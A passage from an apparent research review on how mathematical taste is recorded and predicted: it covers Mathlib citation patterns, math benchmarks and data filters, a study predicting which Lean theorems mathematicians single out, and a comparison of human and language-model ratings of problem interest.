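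The links are a poor guide to importance. The most used entry, with 89,936 citations, is the machinery that interprets numerals, and the second, with 69,580, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100. Lean inserts 74.2% of all links automatically. PageRank does not remove the problem, because its top two entries are the one that constructs a category and more machinery for numerals. The compression score I₁ by Aksenov and colleagues relies on a similar random walk, so it may also give high scores to some of this machinery.

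Within the library, 44.8% of theorems have no citations. Many of them are by-products. When a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication, a program can copy it for addition, and the originals and their copies make up nearly 12% of the library. In a section on additive equivalences, 92% of the theorems are uncited, compared with 15% in a section on analytic functions. People wanted other uncited theorems for their own sake, so a theorem with no citations can be either a goal or something nobody chose to write.

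Contributors deliberately mark proved statements in one way, by labelling each one "theorem" or "lemma". Lean treats the two labels identically. Li and colleagues recovered the labels from the source code and found 129,444 theorems and 46,123 lemmas, whereas lemmas outnumber theorems on arXiv. On average, other entries cite a theorem 5.16 times and a lemma 3.52 times, but the label is only a rough guide to how often a statement is cited. The rule that two functions are equal if they agree on every input is labelled "lemma" and has 15,574 citations, while more than a third of the entries labelled "theorem" have none.

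### Competition problems and research benchmarks

Competition organisers select problems that are hard because they need ingenuity rather than advanced theory. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, participating countries propose problems, a committee draws up a shortlist, and the team leaders choose six. The problems have to be new, quick to understand and solvable with school mathematics. Frieder and colleagues describe the typical result as an elementary statement whose proof needs a highly ingenious technique, which is close to von Neumann's description of a good problem. But an olympiad problem doesn't have to lead to further mathematics, and one that needed a new theory would be useless in a four-and-a-half-hour exam.

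AI developers narrow the choice of problems further because they want answers that a program can mark. Frieder and colleagues point out that most test sets therefore favour questions with a single, usually numerical, answer. Such sets leave out explaining a phenomenon, finding a good definition and proposing a conjecture. The two best-known sets of the early 2020s were GSM8K, with 8,500 school word problems, and MATH, with 12,500 competition problems. Frieder and colleagues consider both largely irrelevant to mathematical practice.

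The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems by mathematicians, again with answers that a program can check, and sorted them into difficulty tiers. Its later collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, records something closer to taste. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) explains that working mathematicians contribute the problems and must write a program that can verify a solution. Epoch AI also grades each problem by how much a solution would matter, from moderately interesting up to breakthrough, which makes the collection a rare source of importance ratings given before anyone knows the answer.

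The need for a verifier still favours problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they do not qualify. HorizonMath, a similar benchmark with 101 problems, has the same restriction. It accepts formulas for known quantities, improved solutions to optimisation problems, and constructions of objects that may not exist.

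Formal proof removes this restriction but introduces the choices people made in building Mathlib. The organisers of lean-eval, a benchmark hosted by Lean, want problems whose statements mostly use existing Mathlib definitions and whose solutions current public models can't find. A field that Mathlib's maintainers have neglected will therefore supply few problems. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures written in Lean, tags each entry with its subject and whether it is open, solved or a textbook exercise, so a famous conjecture and an obscure one can have the same tags.

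The Erdős problems database, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, reflects one person's taste because it collects problems that Paul Erdős posed. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of them, and the site lists the amounts. The prizes are rough ratings that mix how much Erdős wanted an answer with how hard he expected it to be. The list also includes problems that had already been solved. Alexander and colleagues mention cases in which AI tools "solved" Erdős problems that people had settled decades earlier, but nobody had connected the old result to the question.

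The conjectures in OEIS Open passed through several layers of selection. They come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, whose volunteer editors reject contrived and uninteresting sequences. The group that first assembled the set started from 2,649 open conjectures and asked Google's model Gemini to pick 500 that were "mathematically interesting", not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Adamczewski used the 492 that remained after technical exclusions. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. The final set reflects Sun's interests, the editors' standards and Gemini's estimate of what people find interesting, but no one has measured how much each contributed.

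### Filters and weights

Language models also help select training data for other models. The mathematical web pages in the Olmo 3 corpus come from FineMath, a collection that the AI company Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl. Hugging Face used Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to grade sample pages on a five-point scale for how well they teach mathematics. It then trained a smaller classifier to predict those grades and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 34 billion tokens. It wanted clear explanations and step-by-step solutions rather than advanced academic writing.

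Repeating the data strengthens the effect. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 150 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so the developers must have repeated the collection more than four times. This is sensible for a model that has to help with homework, but it means that the most concentrated mathematics in the corpus leans towards pages that a language model scored highly as teaching. A dense but important research announcement would probably score badly.

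Other filters are unrelated to quality. Alexander and colleagues release only the arXiv theorems whose authors chose a permissive licence, and their software discards statements shorter than eight characters as likely errors. Jenne and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to decide whether an author was posing a conjecture or only mentioning one as background. A stronger model then rejected 337 of the remaining 2,261, so the first filter had made a fair number of mistakes.

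### What nobody writes down

Frieder and colleagues note that mathematicians working together often exchange high-level ideas quickly in conversation, and that little of this reaches any dataset. They recommend collecting "motivated proofs", an idea George Pólya introduced in 1949, in which the author must explain where each step came from. Formal libraries omit even more. Li and colleagues list motivating insights, instructive counterexamples, historical context and analogies between fields among the connections that a proof assistant cannot represent.

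Negative judgments are even scarcer. Journals keep most referee reports confidential, failed attempts stay in notebooks, and a speaker whose seminar audience loses interest may drop the problem. Withdrawn preprints are a partial exception, because their authors often give a reason. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawals, in which 2.5% of the authors had discovered that their results were already known. However, that is a judgment about novelty, and authors don't need to withdraw a paper because it is uninteresting.

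A small example shows why the missing judgments matter. Suppose that mathematicians think of statement A 1,000 times and bother to write it down in 10% of cases. They think of statement B only 100 times but write it down every time. Each statement then appears 100 times in the literature. In general, if c(x) is how often people consider a statement x and v(x) is the fraction of those occasions on which they record it, the corpus shows only the product

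n(x) = c(x) · v(x)

and v is the part that reflects taste. Any other pair of values with the same product fits the corpus equally well. More text of the same kind makes n more precise without separating the two factors. A model could make progress if authors also wrote about their preferences, or if something else revealed what they had considered.

Researchers usually work around the lack of rejected results by comparing published results with one another, for example those in a paper's introduction with those later in the paper. All of these results were judged worth publishing, so a model can do well on the comparison without being able to predict what mathematicians would refuse to write up. Machine-generated statements could serve as rejects, but the obvious ones are too easy to rule out. For example, Yin and Gao's group identity contains an extra factor that cancels, which anyone can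 spot without knowing what makes a theorem valuable. The useful negative examples are statements that a competent person took seriously and then dropped.

A few places may record statements that people passed over. Mathlib's contributors submit changes and reviewers discuss them in public, with almost 2,000 changes waiting for review in September 2025. Many rejections concern style or maintenance, so someone would have to pick out those that concern mathematical content. The encyclopedia of integer sequences keeps a revision history for each entry. AI-written code may soon supply many more passed-over statements. Mathlib's maintainers judged in March 2026 that such code fell far short of the library's standards. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin to send it to a separate library called "merely true", which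 would ignore duplication, generality and documentation. If that library also recorded which of its theorems people later moved into Mathlib, it would contain both accepted and passed-over statements, which the written record now lacks.

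## Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

In *AI and artistic taste*, a thread on a chat forum for Lean users, Commelin (2021) wished for an AI that could tell Mathlib's main results from its helper lemmas. He thought dull helper lemmas made up about 95% of the library. He also wondered whether an AI would recognise quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about which numbers are squares modulo a prime, as important and elegant as well as true. Gabriel Ebner replied by asking where the examples of bad theorems would come from.

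Five years later, Gangloff avoided this problem by comparing Mathlib's theorems with one another. Contributors have singled out a small number of them in ways that leave a written record, and the rest can serve as the less interesting examples. Gangloff tested how well a simple statistical model and a language model could each pick out the chosen theorems.

### Marked, listed and named theorems

The study covers 237,115 theorems from one version of Mathlib. It excludes theorems that Lean generates automatically and those that only support the software. Each theorem has up to three labels.

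A theorem is marked if the documentation at the top of its file lists it as a main result. The template in the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* includes a "Main results" heading for this purpose. In *spaces after section headings in module docstrings*, Buzzard (2025) quotes the file on discriminants of number fields, which lists two results under such a heading. One is Hermite's theorem that, inside a fixed larger field, only finitely many number fields have a discriminant below a given size. The 3,205 marked theorems make up about 1.4% of the total.

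A theorem is labeled as listed if it appears on one of four lists that the community keeps alongside Mathlib: an overview of the library by subject, the topics of an undergraduate curriculum, over a thousand theorems drawn from Wikipedia, and a well-known list of 100 theorems. Only 414 theorems have this label. The list of 100 shows how personal such a selection can be. Paul and Jack Abad chose the theorems by their place in the literature, the quality of the proof and the unexpectedness of the result, according to University of Texas slides titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a web page, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems* (2026), that tracks which of the 100 have computer-checked proofs. He calls the list "rather arbitrary" and records complaints about what it leaves out. The list includes the rule for divisibility by 3 but not the Poincaré conjecture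 or the classification of finite simple groups.

A theorem counts as named if its comment includes a name for it, such as "Fermat's little theorem" or "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality". A text search found 1,684 named theorems, but it also matched phrases such as "Key technical lemma". Gangloff therefore repeated the analysis on the 1,098 theorems named after people and reached the same conclusions.

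The three labels overlap little. For any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one have both. It is therefore more informative when the same properties predict all three than it would be if the labels mostly marked the same theorems.

### The features and the judge

The statistical model uses 15 measurements of each theorem, all available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, including its length, the number of hypotheses, its surprisal for two language models, and how much it differs from earlier entries. Others describe the proof, including its length relative to the statement and its dependency height, which is the longest chain of results beneath the theorem. One measures how many areas of mathematics the theorem draws on:

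H(x) = − Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the theorem's direct dependencies that come from area k. H is 0 if they all come from algebra, 1 if they come equally from algebra and topology, and 2 if they come equally from four areas.

Proofs are longer in some areas than in others, so Gangloff replaced each measurement with its percentile among theorems from the same area. The model then multiplies each percentile φₖ(x) by a weight wₖ and adds the results:

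I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

The probability that people single out the theorem is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + I(x)))

where b accounts for how rare the label is. Raising the score I(x) by 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that best separate the labelled theorems from the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it assumes that a theorem is more likely to be singled out the more interesting people find it. To keep the test fair, theorems from the same file never appeared in both the fitting data and the test data.

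The language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was not trained on the labels. It rated each theorem, with its name hidden, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark theorem. Gangloff calculated the score by averaging the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for a 3, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 5 give a score of 3.7.

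### How well they predict

The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other theorem from the same area of mathematics. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in the library | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
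| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The 15 features together predict better than any one of them alone, and adding the judge improves the predictions further, so the judge must provide information that the features don't.

These rankings are good, but they would make a poor filter because so few theorems are marked. A program with an AUROC near 0.78 might find two thirds of the marked theorems while also flagging a quarter of the others. In Mathlib, that would mean about 27 false positives for every marked theorem it found.

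Information about how later theorems use a result adds almost nothing to the model's 15 features, changing the AUROC by at most 0.003. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that the most cited entries in Mathlib are mostly technical machinery. It is also useful for building systems that explore mathematics, which must decide what to keep before anyone has used it. The evidence for theories that equate interest with compression is mixed. One usage measure, the amount of text the library saves by stating a theorem once, didn't help. But the best single predictor, dependency height, is closely related to how long a theorem becomes with all its definitions written out.

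The people who mark theorems and the people who list them seem to respond to different things. Proof features alone predict marked theorems better than statement features alone (0.756 against 0.674), while statement features are better for listed theorems (0.800 against 0.744). A file's main result may look unremarkable until one sees how much work went into it, whereas listed theorems tend to have statements that stand out.

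Gangloff also checked for several shortcuts. Main results tend to come at the end of a file, but adding a theorem's position improved the AUROC by at most 0.01. Labelled theorems were also harder for an automatic prover. Given 32 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 8% of the labelled theorems in a sample, compared with 38% of theorems chosen at random. This difficulty was largely redundant with the existing features, and adding it improved the AUROC by only about 0.01.

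### What the judge adds

Comparing the features with a judge that sees only the statement is unfair, because several of the features come from the proof. Gangloff therefore showed the judge the full proofs of about 24,000 theorems, which raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 on every label. On this subset, the judge scored 0.761 and the features 0.748 on marked theorems, and the judge scored 0.794 and the features 0.812 on named ones. Both differences could be due to chance. On listed theorems, the judge scored 0.820 and the features 0.775, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.091.

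The judge's lead was about the same on every list, between 0.046 and 0.061, which is evidence against the explanation that it recalls famous statements even without their names. Recall should give it the largest lead on the lists of landmark theorems and little or no lead on the undergraduate curriculum, which contains many ordinary results. Recall should also give it a lead on named theorems, which are well known almost by definition, but it had none there. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned which theorems mathematicians treat as canonical. The 15 features can't contain this information, because it depends on the community's habits as well as on the theorem.

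This is a reasonable interpretation, though the contrast between memory and knowledge of the canon is less sharp than it sounds. A model learns that a result is taught in most undergraduate courses by reading many course notes, which is also a kind of memory. Such notes are easy to find on the general web, so the model may have learned little of this from research mathematics. The evidence does rule out the simplest explanation, that the judge rewards only fame. Part of the lead may also come from history. A theorem that settles an old problem is valued partly because the problem was open for so long, and none of the 15 features records that length of time.

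### Shared taste and individual taste

To find out how far the three groups agree, Gangloff fitted them together, giving them a common set of weights w₀ and each group c its own small correction δ꜀. The share of the common weights is the fraction of a group's above-chance signal that survives when the common weights replace the group's own:

s = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

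For marked theorems this is

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%

and the same calculation gives 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The groups' choices therefore follow nearly the same pattern.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because each group's own choices helped determine the common weights. Gangloff also ran a harder test, fitting the model to one label and using it to predict another. Applying the same formula to those results shows that weights fitted to marked theorems keep 87% of the signal for listed theorems and 83% for named ones. Weights fitted to named theorems keep only 73% of the signal for marked ones. The labels still agree a lot, but the differences are no longer negligible.

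Under the common weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long relative to its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several areas. It also scores higher if it is unlike earlier results and spells out its hypotheses. It scores lower if a general language model assigns its statement a low probability, or if the statement closely resembles something the proof uses. Only the directions of these effects are reliable, not their sizes, because some features are nearly interchangeable. The groups differ in emphasis. The lists favour theorems that rest on many earlier results, while the contributors who mark main results care more about novelty and hardly at all about the length of the statement.

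Giving each area of mathematics its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, by 0.010 to 0.026, and the result was much the same across about 30 subject categories on arXiv. Separate weights are noisier because each set is fitted to fewer theorems, and any real differences in taste between areas were too small to make up for that. One might expect larger differences, since Gowers once contrasted combinatorics, where people prize solving problems, with areas where they prize building theories. The result doesn't show that algebraists and probabilists want the same things, because no weighting of lengths and depths could reveal whether one group cared about symmetry and the other about sharp estimates.

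The features detect personal taste that persists from paper to paper, but it is weak. Gangloff looked at which theorems 500 prolific arXiv authors stated in the introductions of their papers, split each author's papers at random into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from everyone else's. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the same subject category and 0.01 for two different authors. Knowing an author's deviation improved predictions on new papers by only 0.008. Some of the deviation may also reflect habits of presentation, since an author who likes short introductions will leave more theorems out.

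### Beyond Mathlib

The method works less well on ordinary research papers. Gangloff took 20,144 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which of each paper's results its authors had stated in the introduction. The statement features reached 0.529, barely better than chance, and the proof features reached 0.626. The judge, which saw only the statements, reached 0.669. In an informal proof, authors leave most dependencies unstated, so a program can't measure the depth that was so informative in Mathlib. The comparison is also harder because the same authors thought the competing theorems were worth including.

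Metamath and HOL Light are formal libraries with different logics and different contributors. Only five of the features carry over to both. Gangloff used weights fitted entirely in Mathlib to predict which Metamath theorems belong to the list of 100, with an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted in Metamath. On theorems named after people, the Mathlib weights did better than weights fitted in the library being tested, with 0.672 against 0.654 in Metamath and 0.749 against 0.715 in HOL Light. They did worse on HOL Light's version of the list of 100, with 0.686 against 0.739, though only 27 theorems there had the label. They failed on results with other kinds of name, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. The Mathlib weights ranked those Metamath results below average, with an AUROC of 0.416.

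The labels in the three libraries are not independent, which makes the transfer less impressive. All three use the same list of 100 theorems, and Sylow's theorems have the same name everywhere. But these theorems have long proofs and deep dependencies in three quite different systems, so the pattern is not a quirk of how people write Lean.

### Predicting later choices

Many of the labelled theorems have been well known for decades, so both the features and the judge could be detecting reputation. To check this, Gangloff went back to four dates in Mathlib's history, fitted the model to the lists as they stood then, and predicted which theorems the curators would add later. The features reached 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. But the additions included results such as Roth's theorem, which was part of the canon long before anyone formalised it. The test therefore shows that the judge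 can predict which theorems curators will add, but not that it can predict which ones mathematicians will come to value.

Citations are a better test, because other people decide what to cite. In 4,244 arXiv papers, Gangloff found theorems that later authors had cited by number. The features and the judge together predicted which theorems were cited with an AUROC of 0.601. The original authors' choices about whether to put a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or a lemma predicted citations a little better, with an AUROC of 0.625. Combining all of this information raised the AUROC to about 0.65.

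The strongest evidence comes from the 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models, where memorisation could not help. The judge scored 0.702 at picking out the results from the introduction, up from 0.674 on older papers in the same categories, and the features scored 0.590, up from 0.526. Gaps in the older source files probably explain the rise. On the new papers, weights fitted to the older papers worked almost as well as weights fitted to the new ones.

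The readability of the statements may also explain part of the judge's success on papers. A theorem in an introduction has to make sense before the paper sets up its notation, so authors often state it in a more self-contained way. Gangloff kept the introduction's version and discarded near-identical repeats from later in the paper. Rewriting all the statements in the same self-contained style and rerunning the test would show how much this matters.

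### Definitions and dull variants

Good definitions are as much a matter of taste as good theorems, but the results for definitions are weak. Mathlib's documentation singles out 2,735 main definitions among 43,306. The features available at the time of writing reached 0.609 and the judge only 0.549. Weights learned from theorems were almost useless, at 0.522. The best predictor was how often people later used a definition, at 0.677, but the form of a definition did not help to predict its later use. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. If so, a model that judges a new definition from its wording alone misses most of what people value in it.

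Choosing the best version of a theorem is also hard. Take the theorem that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A specialisation would say this only for n = 1,000, and a weakening might add the pointless assumption that n is even. These statements are true but nobody would write them down, so they are closer than most machine-made examples to the statements that mathematicians reject and that never appear in the literature. Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write such variants for 1,467 singled-out theorems, along with generalisations and trivial rewordings, and kept those that an automatic prover could prove. The task was to pick the original from a group of statements, typically six.

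A model fitted to this task chose the original in 55% of groups, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for guessing. It relied mainly on one kind of feature, the surprisal of a statement given the text before it in the file. This feature alone identified the original in 54% of groups, and without it the model's accuracy fell to 33%. Contributors write the preceding text to lead up to the original theorem, so that text helps reveal which statement is the original.

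Even the model's remaining advantage over guessing came from learning how Qwen writes each type of variant, rather than anything about why mathematicians prefer the original. Gangloff removed features that reveal how a variant was built, left one type of variant out of the fitting, and tested the model on that type. The model preferred the original to a weakening 55% of the time, to a generalisation 56% of the time, and to a specialisation only 16% of the time.

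The judge's 34% is barely better than the reduced model's 33%, but this comparison has its own flaw because the same language model wrote the variants and judged them, and it may well rate its own wording as natural. Still, 34% is a poor result for a choice that a mathematics student would often find easy. The judge rated each statement separately, so it could not use the fact that one was a special case of another. It might do much better if given the whole group at once.

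### Limits of the evidence

Being singled out is only a proxy for interest. A curriculum needs theorems with proofs short enough for a lecture, and a theorem may be named after whoever was first or best known. These biases affect the three labels differently, so they probably don't explain what the labels have in common. They could explain some of the differences, so the study's estimate of how much the groups' tastes differ is less certain than its evidence that they agree.

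Gangloff also tried Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, and its ratings agreed closely with Qwen's. Both judges date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the finding that 15 simple measurements can match a language model may not hold for current ones. A study of a related question suggests that newer judges are good at this kind of comparison. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) asked topologists which of two Lean proofs takes the less standard route. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, agreed with the majority of three topologists on 60 of 76 pairs, while a score computed from the proofs' dependencies agreed on 53. The sample is too small to show that GPT-5 Mini was better than the score. The topologists were unanimous on only 49 pairs, so their majority vote is an imperfect standard for testing either method.

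The groups may also agree because the people who mark, list and name theorems have mostly taken similar courses and read similar books. Gangloff accepts this and calls the result intersubjective, meaning that people in one culture agree, which doesn't show that interest is a property of the theorems. Evidence about beauty, a related kind of judgment, is mixed. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) reports that British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates largely agreed. But it also describes one experiment in which pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly if they knew it came from a celebrated collection of beautiful proofs, and another in which mathematics students agreed with one another more than students without university mathematics did.

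This objection matters less for a language model than for a philosopher. If mathematicians acquire a taste from textbooks, a model could acquire it from the same textbooks. Their shared schooling would limit how far the model's judgments apply outside the mathematical community, but the judgments would still be that community's.

The results show that the models' outputs partly reflect what mathematicians chose to write. They also support the stronger claim that a language model can predict which theorems mathematicians will value. The judge did this on papers it could not have read, though it got about three pairs in ten wrong. It did poorly on definitions and variants, so this ability covers only part of mathematical taste.

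The study doesn't show that the judge represents mathematicians as people with beliefs and aims. The judge knows which results the community treats as canonical, but a model could store that as a list of results that appear on syllabuses. The prompt also asked only about working mathematicians in general. Researchers could go further by using the individual differences among the 500 authors. They could give a language model several of an author's earlier papers and see whether it predicts that author's next introduction better than it does with papers by someone else in the same field. If the effect is as small as the one Gangloff measured, the test would need a great many authors.

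## Comparing human and model ratings of mathematical problems

The lists and introductions that Gangloff studied record what a group settled on but don't show any disagreement within it, since a theorem is either on a list of landmarks or not. Ratings can show that disagreement. A language model could learn the community's average opinion well and still miss the range of opinions.

### How far mathematicians agree

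Much of the research on human ratings concerns proofs. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, used methods from social psychology to find out what mathematicians mean by words such as "deep" and "elegant". Mathematicians' descriptions of proofs varied along four dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, contrary to the classical view. A single score for quality or interest mixes several of these dimensions, so two people who see a proof the same way could score it differently because one cares more about its usefulness and the other about its beauty.

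Mathematicians often disagree about the qualities of a proof. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2016) asked 112 mathematicians how accurately each of twenty adjectives described one proof of Sylvester's theorem, which says that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a well-known book of especially beautiful proofs, but the mathematicians disagreed widely about it on all four dimensions the study measured.

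Published opinions may understate this disagreement. In a later experiment, *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgments tend to conform to other people's. If mathematicians also conform when they write, the praise in a model's training data will show more agreement than exists in private.

These results may be compatible with the broad agreement about beauty that Sa and colleagues found between groups of mathematicians and students. The averages of large groups can agree closely even when the individuals in each group differ a lot, because their differences cancel out.

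Interest has received less attention than beauty. Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, examined 5,087 arXiv papers and found that authors apply the words "interesting" and "important" to far more than definitions, theorems and proofs. Quaresma and Graziani published the analysis of a survey on interesting geometric theorems in 2026. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) described a plan for such a survey, starting with a network of 49 experts from 19 countries. The experts would recall an occasion in class when they had called a theorem interesting, name theorems they found interesting, and give at least five adjectives to explain why. Such answers can be used to study the words people use to explain their interest. They are less useful for measuring agreement, since people who choose their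 own examples may never judge the same theorem.

### A direct comparison with language models

Mishra, Machino and colleagues had people and language models rate the same problems in *A Matter of Interest* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised). Their main group of human raters was 63 people with college experience of mathematics, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The instructions asked people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting.

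Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. The ten came from a set of 18, which consisted of eight competition problems, a near-copy of each, and two controls. In one problem, Lucius counts backward from 100 by sevens and the solver must find his tenth number, while in the near-copy the solver must find his fifth. Each person saw one version of each competition problem and both controls, which were a tricky system of equations and the question "What is 28 + 13?" Mishra and colleagues discarded the ratings of anyone who gave that sum more than 90 for interest.

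The 12 models came from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Mishra and colleagues gave them nearly the same instructions as the human participants and collected 20 responses from each model. They left the interpretation of interest to the models and asked for the models' own ratings, whereas Gangloff asked models to predict what people would say. A model's own rating might not reflect divisions in human opinion, even if the model could predict them.

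### Agreement on averages

Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings of each problem and calculated R², the squared correlation between the people's averages and each model's. R² is 1 if the two sets of averages fit a straight line perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 and was highest for the Mistral models. When they repeatedly split the people into two random halves, the average R² between the halves was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87).

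It would be a mistake to conclude that the best model predicts people better than people do. Each half contains only about 15 ratings of most problems, so its averages are noisy. The averages for the whole group, which the models had to match, are more reliable. The usual way to estimate their reliability is the Spearman–Brown formula

2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. Here r is about √0.72 ≈ 0.85, so the reliability is about 0.92. A perfect predictor of the underlying averages would therefore reach an R² of about 0.92, which leaves the best model well short.

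The controls probably inflate all these values. Nearly all people and models should rate 28 + 13 as duller than a competition problem, so this one question can create a correlation by itself. Suppose the ratings of 16 other problems have a standard deviation of 10 for both people and a model, and R² is 0.25. Adding one question that both rate 30 points below average raises R² to 0.45. Mishra and colleagues report no correlations without the controls, so the size of the effect is unknown. The controls should also raise the agreement between the human halves, so comparing models with people is safer than relying on the values themselves.

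The near-copies also leave the study with closer to ten independent problems than 18, which is very few for ranking 12 models. Someone who finds Lucius's tenth number dull will probably find his fifth dull too.

The choice of raters and problems also limits what the averages can show about mathematical taste. The raters did not include a group of research mathematicians, and most of the problems came from school competitions. Competition problems don't have to lead to further mathematics, so a model could match these ratings and still have poor judgment about research.

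### Matching the spread of opinions

R² is also blind to some large errors. A model that rated every problem exactly 20 points too high would have an R² of 1, and so would one whose average ratings were perfect but which never reproduced any of the disagreement among people. To detect such failures, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of ratings has to move to become another. For two sets of n ratings, both sorted from lowest to highest, it is

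W = (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model that answers 50 every time has the right average, but its distance from the people's ratings is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30)/4 = 20. Another model answers 30, 50, 70 and 90. Its average is 10 points too high, but its distance is only 10 because it has the right spread.

Mishra and colleagues calculated this distance for each problem and averaged the results. They ran most models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could be run only at the default of 1.0.

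| Ratings compared with people's | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | – |
| o3 | 21.9 | – |

The distance between random halves of the human sample was 9.5. Only Mistral 7B's confidence interval overlapped with the human one, and it is among the smallest and oldest models in the study. The other models' large distances could come from a lack of diversity or from rating everything too high or too low. Reporting the differences in average and spread separately would have distinguished these explanations.

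Mistral 7B's good result depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, its distance rises to 19.0, close to that of much larger models. The model may be erratic, since most of the Mistral models also did poorly at matching people's ratings of difficulty. Alternatively, pretraining may give a model roughly the human spread of opinions, which later training narrows. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it includes no models that had only been pretrained.

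Combining models worked better. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 possible combinations of two or more of the 12 models. The best pool, made up of the three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07. Because the best of so many pools could have won partly by luck, they also chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest. The distance was about the same, at 9.13, although the winning pool changed. This check is weaker if a problem could be used to choose the pool and its near-copy to test it.

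A distance of 9.07 is slightly below the human value of 9.5, but this comparison has the same flaw as the one for R². The human halves are small, so they would differ somewhat by chance alone. Mishra and colleagues compared 30 ratings from each pool with the ratings of everyone who had rated the problem. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a pool that imitated people perfectly should have a distance of roughly 7.

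A pool of models with the right spread also doesn't necessarily represent disagreement. Suppose that one model always answers 30 and another always answers 70. If four people gave ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, each model alone has a distance of 25 from those ratings, but the two together have a distance of 10, even though each still gives only one answer. Pooling models is a sensible way to stop a single model's ratings from dominating a product, and Mishra and colleagues recommend using several models for this reason. But the pool's smaller distance is poor evidence that any of the models has learned how a community divides.

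A model could match the distribution of human ratings on every problem and still miss how each person's ratings are related. If half the raters love counting problems and dislike algebra, and the other half have the opposite taste, both kinds of problem receive the same mixture of high and low ratings. A model that picked at random from that mixture would match the distribution on each problem, but its ratings would not follow either group's taste. To reproduce those tastes, it would need to infer a rater's taste from a few ratings and use it to predict the others, as the model in the example of the two schools infers who is writing. The ten ratings from each Prolific participant would allow a small test of this, but Mishra and colleagues compared only the distributions for whole groups.

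### Interest and difficulty

Most of the models' ratings of interest closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. Mishra and colleagues calculated R² between each rater's scores for interest and difficulty across the problems. For people it averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across individuals. For the four models they classed as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, it was 0.90 or higher at the default temperature, and o3 reached 0.96. GPT-5 was at 0.86 and most of the others were also above 0.8, so the pattern isn't limited to reasoning models. The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout at 0.62 and Mistral 7B at 0.41.

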